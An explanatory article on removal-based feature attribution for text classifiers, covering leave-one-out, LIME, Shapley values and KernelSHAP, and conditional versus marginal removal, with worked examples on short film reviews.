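# Explaining a Model's Prediction by Deleting Words: Assumptions, Failures and Agreement with Human Judgement

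## Measuring a word's importance by taking it out

Removal-based feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by deleting part of the input, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. If deleting a word from a film review greatly lowers the model's predicted probability that the review is positive, that word gets a high importance score. If the output hardly changes, the score is close to zero. Researchers use the method on photographs, medical records and text, where the parts are usually words.

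Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify this reasoning with the "method of difference" of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill's method compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance and attributes any difference in outcome to that circumstance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee found 26 published methods that work this way. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model output they track, and how they summarise the results for a reader. A feature is any piece of the input that the method treats as a unit, such as a word, a patch of pixels or a patient's age. Some of the methods are global and describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Others give a local explanation, such as word scores for a single review, which explains why a model gave a particular output for a particular input.

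### Confidence and the leave-one-out score

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of classes, for instance positive and negative reviews. A neural classifier first computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits z_1, …, z_K of the K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the logits are 2.2 for positive and 0 for negative, the probability of positive is 9.03 / (9.03 + 1), or 0.90.

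The simplest removal method, leave-one-out, takes out one word at a time. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the score of word x_i in a text x as

g(x_i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

where f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to class y, and y is the class it predicted for the full text. The order of the subtraction makes a fall in confidence come out as a positive score. A positive score therefore marks a word that supported the prediction, and a negative score marks a word without which the model would have been surer.

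*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) discusses a real five-word review, "Diane Lane shines in unfaithful" (*Unfaithful* is the film's title). The paper colours the words but gives no numbers, so the probabilities in this table are invented, only to show the arithmetic.

| Word removed | Text the model receives | Probability of "positive" | Score |
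|---|---|---|---|
| none | Diane Lane shines in unfaithful | 0.90 | |
| Diane | Lane shines in unfaithful | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Lane | Diane shines in unfaithful | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| shines | Diane Lane in unfaithful | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| in | Diane Lane shines unfaithful | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| unfaithful | Diane Lane shines in | 0.97 | −0.07 |

The prediction depends on "shines". Without it, the classifier would predict negative with probability 0.55, but the formula still uses the probability of positive. "Unfaithful" scores below zero because this imaginary classifier treats the title as an ordinary unflattering adjective. The five scores add up to 0.43, and the definition doesn't require them to add up to 0.90.

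Deleting each word in turn from a text of n words takes n extra runs of the model. This requires little computation for a short review but a lot for a long document, and researchers are still working on ways to reduce it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out value for a language model's prompt at once. The number of runs depends on the acceptable error, not on the prompt's length, provided the model's output changes smoothly enough as words are faded out.

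Papers differ in which quantity they track and how they remove the word. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) lists both a difference of probabilities and a difference of logits. These can be far apart because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1, although Wallace and colleagues call them equivalent in a footnote. If the negative logit stays at 0, a fall in the positive logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability of positive by less than 0.02, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46. To remove a word, one can delete it and close the gap, set its vector to zero, or replace it with a placeholder. Each method produces an ablated input, which is an input with one or more features missing.

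### From grey squares to missing words

The removal method came to text from computer vision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered that probability, and the most likely label became "tennis ball".

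Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, applied a similar method to sentences. They removed each word of a caption in turn and scored the word by how far the network's internal representation of the sentence moved, so the score did not depend on classes or confidence. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they process text one word after another. One of them matched captions to pictures, which made the effect of removing a word easy to see. Without the word "baby", the best match for one caption was a picture of a grown man lying on a bed.

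Later authors usually cite Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) for leave-one-out. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, which appeared at the end of the same year, proposed erasing a word, a component of a word's vector or a unit inside the network, and observing the effect on the model's decision. Its score differs slightly from the formula above. It is the relative change in the negative log-probability of the correct label, whether or not the model predicted that label, averaged over all test examples containing the word. The score therefore describes the word in general rather than its role in one sentence.

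The two measures also use different scales. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.45, leave-one-out gives a score of 0.45. The negative log-probability rises from 0.105 to 0.799, so the relative change gives a score of 6.6. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make such scores negative, but the tables list them as positive.) Scores can become very large when the original negative log-probability is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. This may partly explain why "masterpiece" scored 104 in the most accurate network and 3.3 in the least accurate.

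Li and colleagues also used negative scores to find out why a model made mistakes. Removing "revelatory" from the unfavourable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" improved their network's prediction, as did removing "skip" from the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

The method has stayed in use longer than the recurrent networks of that period. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a new kind of classifier built from large language models. The classifier takes a document, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Cheng and colleagues use the same subtraction as earlier authors, but remove one sentence or table row at a time instead of one word.

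### What a confidence of 0.8 means

Leave-one-out treats a fall in confidence as a loss of evidence, so it matters what confidence measures. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example that 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

Suppose a classifier makes 40 predictions with 0.6 confidence and gets 24 right, and makes 60 with 0.9 confidence and gets 48 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in the first group, but it is overconfident in the second, where only 80% of its predictions are right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, which here is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

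Calibration describes a whole set of predictions, and a well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. A classifier that gave every review in an evenly split collection a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but all its leave-one-out scores would be zero.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the day were overconfident. A 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while a five-layer design from the 1990s had the two nearly equal. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, even after temperature scaling had corrected each image classifier's general over- or underconfidence, calibration error rose for every model tested as the images became less like the training data.

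An ablated text also tends to be unlike the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) define an out-of-distribution input as one that does not come from the data distribution used in training, or in fine-tuning if the model has had a second round of training for its task. They argue that ablated inputs are generally out-of-distribution because they contain things that were absent from the training data, such as a placeholder symbol in the middle of a review.

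Their thought experiment shows an extreme case. Someone trains BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then explains its predictions by replacing words with BERT's mask token, a placeholder. Each input is one word long, so replacing the word always leaves a lone mask token. Every score is the model's output for the original word minus its output for the mask token. No training example indicated what the model should output for the mask token alone, so that output depends largely on the random numbers used to start training and on settings the designer chose.

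### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output, from its plausibility, how convincing people find it. Imagine a classifier whose training reviews happened to praise every film with Diane Lane in it, so that it now predicts "positive" whenever her name appears. A faithful explanation would highlight "Diane Lane", but most readers would be more convinced by an inaccurate explanation that highlighted a word like "shines".

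The mistake matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They argue that human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need one.

They argue that usefulness cannot test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as separate from both faithfulness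 and plausibility.

Cheng and colleagues draw a related distinction for explanations that consist of passages from a document. They separate the passages that influenced a classifier's output from those that bear on the question, and they want to retrieve the second kind. The two can differ whenever a model gets its answer from something other than the relevant text.

### Four assumptions

To take a table of leave-one-out scores as an explanation, one has to assume four things.

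1. Removal takes away information and adds none. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, note that many attribution methods rely on deletion being neutral in this sense. In the example, the output on "Diane Lane in unfaithful" should differ from the output on the full review only because "shines" is missing. Broken grammar, a shorter text or a placeholder symbol should not push the output anywhere. Where the removal operation itself does shift predictions systematically towards certain classes, the shift goes by the name of missingness bias.

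2. Confidence on an ablated input measures the evidence that remains. The figure of 0.45 for "Diane Lane in unfaithful" should reflect how far those four words support a positive reading. This could fail even if deletion were perfectly neutral, for instance in a model that stays confident with almost nothing left to go on, as Feng and colleagues reported for text that people found meaningless.

3. Single scores can summarise words that work together. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strong version of this the linearity assumption, on which the parts of an input contribute independently, and they record it without endorsing it. Take a review that calls a film both "brilliant" and "moving". Removing either word might lower the probability of positive from 0.95 to 0.93, while removing both lowers it to 0.50. Each word then scores 0.02, although the pair is worth 0.45. Sun gives a case from fact-checking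 in which a claim and a piece of evidence both contain the name "Rodney". What supports the verdict is the match between the two, and a score for either occurrence alone cannot express that. LIME and Shapley values, two popular methods that remove many combinations of words, still usually end with one number per word.

4. Readers understand the scores as intended. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect an importance score to show how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against a decision. What people actually see is often a coloured sentence. Wallace and colleagues, for example, divide each word's score by the sentence total and print supporting words in blue and opposing words in red. A reader who meets "unfaithful" in red has to know that the colour describes this model's output on this sentence, and not what the reviewer thought of the film.

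## How deletions become importance scores

For a text of n words, leave-one-out runs the model on the full text and on the n versions with one word missing. There are 2^n possible versions, including the full text and the empty one, and most other removal methods run the model on many more of them. The methods also differ in how they use the results.

### Three choices

Covert and colleagues found that removal methods differ in three choices, which a designer can make independently of one another.

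One choice is how to remove a feature. A method can delete it, replace it with zeros or a placeholder, average the model's output over values from the dataset, fill the gap with a likely value from a generative model, or train a separate model for every subset of features. Hase and colleagues found that some removal operations leave the input further from the training data than others do.

Covert and colleagues consider a feature fully removed only if its original value has no effect on the output. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test because large objects such as mountains stay visible. Replacing a word with its antonym would also fail, since the antonym depends on the original word.

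Another choice is which output to track. A method can track the probability of a class, its logit, or a measure of error such as the negative log-probability of the correct label. The choice matters most when the model is wrong. In a two-class problem, a word that pushes the model towards the wrong answer then gets a positive score if the method tracks the probability of the predicted class, and a negative score if it tracks the probability of the correct label.

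Once these two choices are fixed, every subset of words has a value. Write u(S) for the output when only the words in S remain, and N for the set of all the words. The leave-one-out score of word i is then u(N) − u(N without i). The last choice is how to condense the 2^n values of u into something a person can read. The table shows how six methods combine the three choices. (PredDiff is short for Prediction Difference Analysis, and L2X for Learning to Explain.)

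| Method | What happens to the gap | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out for text | it closes | probability of the predicted class | fall after removing one word |
| PredDiff | values that are likely given the rest of the input fill it | prediction | fall after removing one feature |
| LIME for text | it closes | probability of one class | coefficients of a linear fit |
| KernelSHAP | values from other examples fill it | prediction | Shapley values |
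| LossSHAP | values that are likely given the rest of the input fill it | error on the correct label | Shapley values |
| L2X | a second model, trained to cope with gaps, takes over | closeness to the full prediction | best subset of k features |

Leave-one-out and PredDiff differ only in how they handle the gap left by a deleted word. Many published methods are this similar, and Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new ones by combining the methods' design choices in other ways.

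### Two short reviews

The summaries can disagree even on two-word reviews. Each entry in this table of fictitious numbers is the probability a classifier assigns to "positive" when it receives only the words on the left.

| Words kept | "Funny, charming" | "Not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| only the first ("funny" / "not") | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| only the second ("charming" / "bad") | 0.94 | 0.05 |
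| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The words in "Funny, charming" are redundant, like "brilliant" and "moving" in the earlier example, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of only 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. Adding each word by itself to an empty text instead gives each word a score of 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44.

Wallace and colleagues noticed the redundancy problem when they used a leave-one-out score that replaced confidence with another measure. When a review praised a film in several ways, sometimes no word scored as important.

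The words in "Not bad" depend on each other. Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and "bad" a score of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. These add up to 1.35, more than the full text's probability of 0.90. Adding each word to an empty text instead gives "not" −0.10 and "bad" −0.45, so "bad" supports the positive prediction in the first calculation and counts against it in the second.

For each word of "Not bad", the leave-one-out score is 0.95 higher than the score from adding the word to an empty text. For each word of "Funny, charming", it is 0.43 lower. The difference is positive when the two words reinforce each other, negative when one can substitute for the other, and zero when they contribute independently.

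Leave-one-out accurately measures how a prediction changes when one word is removed and the rest stay. This is useful to someone worried that a single dropped word could change the prediction, but it is a poor guide to each word's share of responsibility for the prediction.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which deletes many words at once, at random, and fits a simple model to the results. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

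Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the published code does with a text that contains d different words:

1. Pick a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely, then pick s of the words at random and delete every copy of them. If "good" occurs ten times, all ten copies go together.
2. Run the classifier on the remaining text and record the probability of the class in question.
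3. Give this damaged text a weight π that shrinks as more words go missing.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 damaged texts, which is the default.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word, with each text counting in proportion to its weight.

The weight depends only on the fraction of words deleted:

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

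The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight drops, and its default is 0.25. For a five-word text, the weights are 0.91 with one word missing, 0.67 with two, 0.34 with three, 0.09 with four and 0.0003 with none left. LIME is a local method because texts with few words missing dominate the fit.

The fit chooses coefficients β to minimise

Σ_i π_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)²

where y_i is the probability recorded for damaged text i, and z_ij is 1 if word j is present in it and 0 if not. The coefficient β_j is the score of word j. The code also applies a penalty on large coefficients, but with 5,000 damaged texts and a few dozen words it makes hardly any difference. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of words and then fit coefficients for those alone.

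Mardaoui and Garreau work out what a coefficient means when the bandwidth is large, so that all the damaged texts count about equally. A word's coefficient is then roughly proportional to the difference between the classifier's mean output on the damaged texts that contain that word and its typical mean output on those that contain some other given word.

At smaller bandwidths, the coefficients are harder to interpret, and their signs can depend on the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so a reader would see the word as evidence against the prediction or for it depending on a setting unrelated to the classifier.

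A linear model can also fit badly. With equal weights on all four versions of "Funny, charming", the best fit has an intercept of 0.61 and a coefficient of 0.225 for each word, so it predicts a probability of 1.06 for the full review. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the model being explained may be too non-linear, even close to the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the damaged texts and showing users the result. This is sensible because users can't tell from the coefficients alone whether the fit is good.

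In LIME's best-known text example, a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of posts held back from training. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The high score for "Posting" matches the training data, where the word occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

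### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the profit of a joint venture among its members. Applied to text, it treats the words as the members. Imagine that the words enter an empty text one at a time in random order, each taking its usual place in the sentence, and that the model runs after every arrival. The Shapley value of a word is the average change in output when it arrives, taken over all possible orders:

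φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ u(S with i) − u(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Two words can be added in only two orders. "Funny" raises the probability by 0.44 if it is added first and by 0.01 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.225. "Charming" has the same value. In the other review, "not" contributes −0.10 if it is added first and 0.85 if it is added second, which averages to 0.375. "Bad" contributes −0.45 if it is added first and 0.50 if it is added second, which averages to 0.025.

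| Word | Leave-one-out | Added to an empty text | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.225 |
| charming | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.225 |
| not | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.375 |
| bad | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.025 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output on the full text and the output on the empty text, here 0.45 for the first review and 0.40 for the second. For "Funny, charming", they reasonably give the two words equal credit. The 0.025 for "bad" is harder to defend because it averages a large negative effect with a large positive one, and a reader who sees only the average would conclude that the classifier almost ignores the word.

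Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and gave an argument for preferring them. They considered explanations that assign one number per feature and add the numbers up. Among these, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once:

- The scores add up to the model's output, counting from a base value.
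- Features absent from the original input score zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's score doesn't go down.

The trouble is the number of model runs. An exact calculation needs u for all 2^n subsets, which is 32 for a five-word review and 1,048,576 for a sentence of 20 words. One way out is to sample random orders and average the changes. Lundberg and Lee found another way, KernelSHAP, by asking which weights would make LIME's linear fit return Shapley values. The answer is

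π(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) )

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets with as many words as S. For the full text and the empty text the formula divides by zero. The infinite weight means that the linear model has to match the classifier exactly at both ends.

We can check this on "Not bad". The intercept must be 0.50, the classifier's output on the empty text, and the two coefficients must add up to 0.40. Within those limits, the linear model that comes closest to the classifier on "not" alone and "bad" alone has coefficients of 0.375 and 0.025, the same as before. It still isn't very close, since it predicts 0.525 for "bad" alone, where the classifier gave 0.05.

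The two sets of weights emphasise different texts. For a five-word review, the next table shows the share of the total weight given to each kind of damaged text.

| Words removed | LIME, default bandwidth | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 30% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 17% | 20% |
| 4 | 4% | 30% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | exact match required |

KernelSHAP therefore depends far more on how the classifier behaves with one or two words left, and few classifiers were trained on such inputs. Covert and colleagues show that other weights turn the same linear fit into further methods. Weighting only the full text and the texts with one word missing makes the coefficients leave-one-out scores, while weighting all subsets equally makes them Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory. Banzhaf values equal Shapley values when there are two words, but not in general. Suppose a review praises a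 film in four words, any one of which is enough to raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.95. Each word then has a leave-one-out score of 0, a Shapley value of 0.1125 and a Banzhaf value of 0.056, so only the Shapley values add up to the total increase of 0.45.

In practice, KernelSHAP fits its linear model to a random sample of subsets. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, point out that the original method gave no guidance on how many subsets to sample and no estimate of the uncertainty in the scores. It was also unclear whether the estimates were right on average. Covert and Lee repeated the calculation 250 times for one prediction about a person's income and found that nearly all the error was random, with virtually no systematic bias. They also reduced the random error by pairing every sampled subset with its complement, the features that the subset leaves out. Two KernelSHAP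 explanations of the same prediction can differ by chance alone, and sampling more subsets makes them more similar.

Sampling still requires a definition of u(S) when words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the remaining features. KernelSHAP simplifies this by drawing the missing features from the dataset without regard to the ones still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent. Neighbouring words clearly aren't, so "the Shapley value of a word" is incomplete unless we know how the method filled in the missing words.

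### Choosing a subset of words

Some methods return a set of words without scores. They may look for the k words that keep the output highest,

maximise u(S) subject to |S| = k

or for the smallest set that keeps it above some threshold t,

minimise |S| subject to u(S) ≥ t

If k is 1, the method has to leave out either "funny" or "charming", although the two are equally good. Covert and colleagues warn that this can mislead users when features overlap. For "Not bad", the best single word is "not", but its probability of 0.40 is worse than the 0.50 for no words at all. With a threshold of 0.8, the method returns both words. This is arguably the most natural account of the review, since neither word alone supports a positive reading.

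An exhaustive search for the best k words out of n takes C(n, k) model runs, which is 15,504 for 5 words out of 20 and 184,756 for 10 out of 20. Methods therefore search only some of the combinations or, like L2X, train a second model to select the words.

Hase and colleagues treated explanation as a search problem. They compared several search methods with LIME and other established techniques on six text classification datasets, giving each method the same computing budget. Only one, which they call Parallel Local Search, consistently did better than trying subsets at random. This counts against the established methods, but only as ways to find subsets that preserve or destroy the model's confidence, and not all of them were designed for that.

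### The gradient shortcut

Neural networks allow a much cheaper estimate of leave-one-out scores. A network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training. The gradient of the output with respect to the embedding v_i gives the rate at which the output changes as each of those numbers changes. If removing a word means setting its embedding to zero, the output without the word is approximately

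f(y | x without x_i) ≈ f(y | x) − v_i · ∂f/∂v_i

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line estimate based on the slope at the current point. Subtracting it from f(y | x) gives the estimated leave-one-out score, the dot product v_i · ∂f/∂v_i. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all n words. Feng and colleagues used this approximation throughout their experiments and report that it selected the same words for removal as computing every deletion in full.

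Their result is good evidence about which words rank last but weaker evidence about the size of the scores, because setting an embedding to zero is a large change and the slope may not stay constant over it. Suppose the negative logit is 0 and the positive logit is 4, with one word contributing 3 of the 4. Removing that word lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.73, a fall of 0.25. The slope at a logit of 4 is only 0.018, so the shortcut estimates a fall of 3 × 0.018 = 0.05, about a fifth of the true value. The shortcut would be exact for the logit itself in this example, because each word adds a fixed amount. In networks that combine words in more complicated ways, it may be inexact even for the logit.

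### What each method measures

| Method | Question it answers | Model runs for n words | For 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How far does confidence fall if only this word disappears? | n + 1 | 21 |
| LIME | In damaged copies of the text, mostly lightly damaged ones, how much does this word's presence add? | the user decides | 5,000 by default |
| Shapley value, exact | How much does this word add on average, over all orders of arrival? | 2^n | 1,048,576 |
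| KernelSHAP | The same, estimated from a sample | the user decides | varies |
| Best subset of k words | Which k words best preserve the prediction on their own? | C(n, k) | 15,504 if k is 5 |
| Gradient shortcut | How fast does confidence start to fall as this word's embedding shrinks? | one forward, one backward | one forward, one backward |

The counts are for one run per subset. A method that fills gaps with values from the dataset and averages the results needs several runs per subset.

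Because attribution methods measure different things, their results often differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want authors to report these along with the scores. Their list of what to report, which covers both gradient and removal methods, includes how a method defines a feature's absence, what it compares the input with, and which altered inputs it samples.

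The two-word reviews support them. In those examples, the table gave the classifier's output on every possible input, and the methods still disagreed. More computing power would not have brought leave-one-out and the Shapley value closer together.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To compare explanations on a common scale, researchers often use two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets with human-marked words. Both measures start from a set r of highlighted words:

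comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence after the highlighted words are gone, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when nothing else is left, and a low value is good. Either can be negative, if the model becomes more confident with less text. For "Funny, charming" the results are:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
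|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |
| funny, charming | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.00 |

Highlighting only "funny" scores almost perfectly on sufficiency but close to zero on comprehensiveness, because "charming" keeps the model's confidence high when "funny" is deleted. An explanation has to include both words to do well on both measures.

Most methods score every word, so DeYoung and colleagues have to decide how many words count as highlighted. In one approach, they take as many top-ranked words as annotators marked on average in that dataset. In another, they calculate each measure with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results, which avoids relying on a single cut-off.

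On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.19 and sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.14 and 0.11 for a gradient method and 0.06 and 0.33 for random scores. LIME does better partly because its scores, like both measures, come from deleting words. Leave-one-out has an even more direct advantage. When an explanation may highlight only one word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score, so no other method can beat leave-one-out.

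## What can be proved about removal-based scores

Every method in the previous section uses u(S), the model's output when only the words in S remain. For most models, u(S) is undefined until someone chooses what to put in place of the deleted words. Several theorems concern that choice and how far to trust the resulting scores, but some guarantee less than they appear to.

### Filling gaps by the laws of probability

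Covert and colleagues treat a classifier's output as an estimate of a conditional probability, the chance that a review is positive given all its words. They read the output on an incomplete review in the same way, as the chance that the review is positive given the words that are left. The first kind of probability then fixes the second, because the chance given a few words has to be an average over everything that could stand in the gaps:

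u(S) = Σ_r q(r | S) × f(y | S, r)

Here r runs over the possible fillings, and q(r | S) is the probability of each filling given the remaining words. Covert and colleagues prove that, for any given input distribution q, this is the only way to extend the model to incomplete inputs that obeys the laws of probability.

Imagine that all reviews are two words long, with these invented frequencies and outputs.

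| Review | Share of all reviews | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 10% | 0.90 |
| very bad | 40% | 0.05 |
| not good | 30% | 0.10 |
| very good | 20% | 0.95 |

Suppose a method removes "not" from "not bad". Conditional removal draws the missing word from reviews that end in "bad", 20% of which start with "not", so the formula gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Marginal removal, which KernelSHAP uses, draws it from all reviews, whatever their last word. Of these, 40% start with "not", so the result is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39. The leave-one-out score of "not" is 0.68 with conditional removal and 0.51 with marginal removal, compared with 0.85 in the earlier example, where the gap closed.

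The proof of uniqueness holds only once the distribution q is fixed. Covert and colleagues point out that replacing features with zeros or default values also fits a distribution in which every feature always has its default value. Drawing each missing feature separately, according to how often its values occur overall, fits a distribution in which all features are independent. Blurring a photograph fits no distribution, and neither does the procedure in TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees. So the laws of probability alone give no reason to prefer conditional removal over a fixed placeholder. That preference requires the further premise that q should match the real data.

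If that premise holds and the model is optimal, meaning that its output equals the true probability of each class given the input, then u(S) equals the true probability of each class given the words in S. Confidence on an ablated input would then measure exactly the evidence that remains, which is the second of the four assumptions behind leave-one-out. Covert and colleagues concede that models are rarely optimal and that the conditional distribution is usually unavailable and hard to estimate.

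### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Conditional removal has a more basic problem. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe a model with two features that are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. The table gives the scores when both features are 1. Janzing and colleagues calculate the Shapley values for the second feature, and the other entries follow from the same setup.

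| | Shapley value, conditional | Shapley value, marginal | Leave-one-out, conditional | Leave-one-out, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature (used) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second feature (ignored) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With conditional removal, the Shapley value gives the ignored feature as much credit as the one that determines the output. Leave-one-out does worse and gives the used feature no credit, because the remaining feature still reveals the removed one's value and the filling restores it. The same would happen with a classifier that reads only "Diane" in a collection where "Diane" and "Lane" always occur together.

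Janzing and colleagues argue that the mistake is to confuse observing an input's value with setting it. Observing the value gives evidence about the other inputs, but setting it doesn't change them. An explanation concerns a computer program, whose inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, one sets it and lets the others vary as they normally do, which is marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee had justified marginal removal only as an approximation to conditional removal, and Janzing and colleagues warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

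Marginal removal also has a drawback, because it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the two-feature example, it needs the model's output when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. A second model could return the second feature and ignore the first. The two models agree on every input in the data, so conditional removal gives them identical scores. Marginal removal instead credits only the feature that each model uses. Whether that is a merit or a defect depends on whether a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is part of what needs explaining.

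*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional removal is right in general. It calls marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". For a linear model with weights β_i, the marginal Shapley value is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the feature's average. Conditional removal moves some credit between correlated features. Take the model x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3, with all averages 0 and all variances 1, and an input where every feature is 1. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third have a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so the last two are nearly equal when ρ is close to 1.

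Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional removal gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model used. A nonzero score would be misleading as a description of the formula, but useful to someone checking whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its designers deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues add that a simple correlation analysis could also find the features that stand in for the omitted one.

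Chen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score in two applications. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant could set up to ten top-ranked features to their average values. Predicted risk fell much more when the features were ranked by marginal scores than by conditional scores. This result is mostly arithmetic, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change in the model's log-odds when a feature moves to its average. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores also improved with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated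 features, so changing the model can bring some of the same benefit as changing how features are removed.

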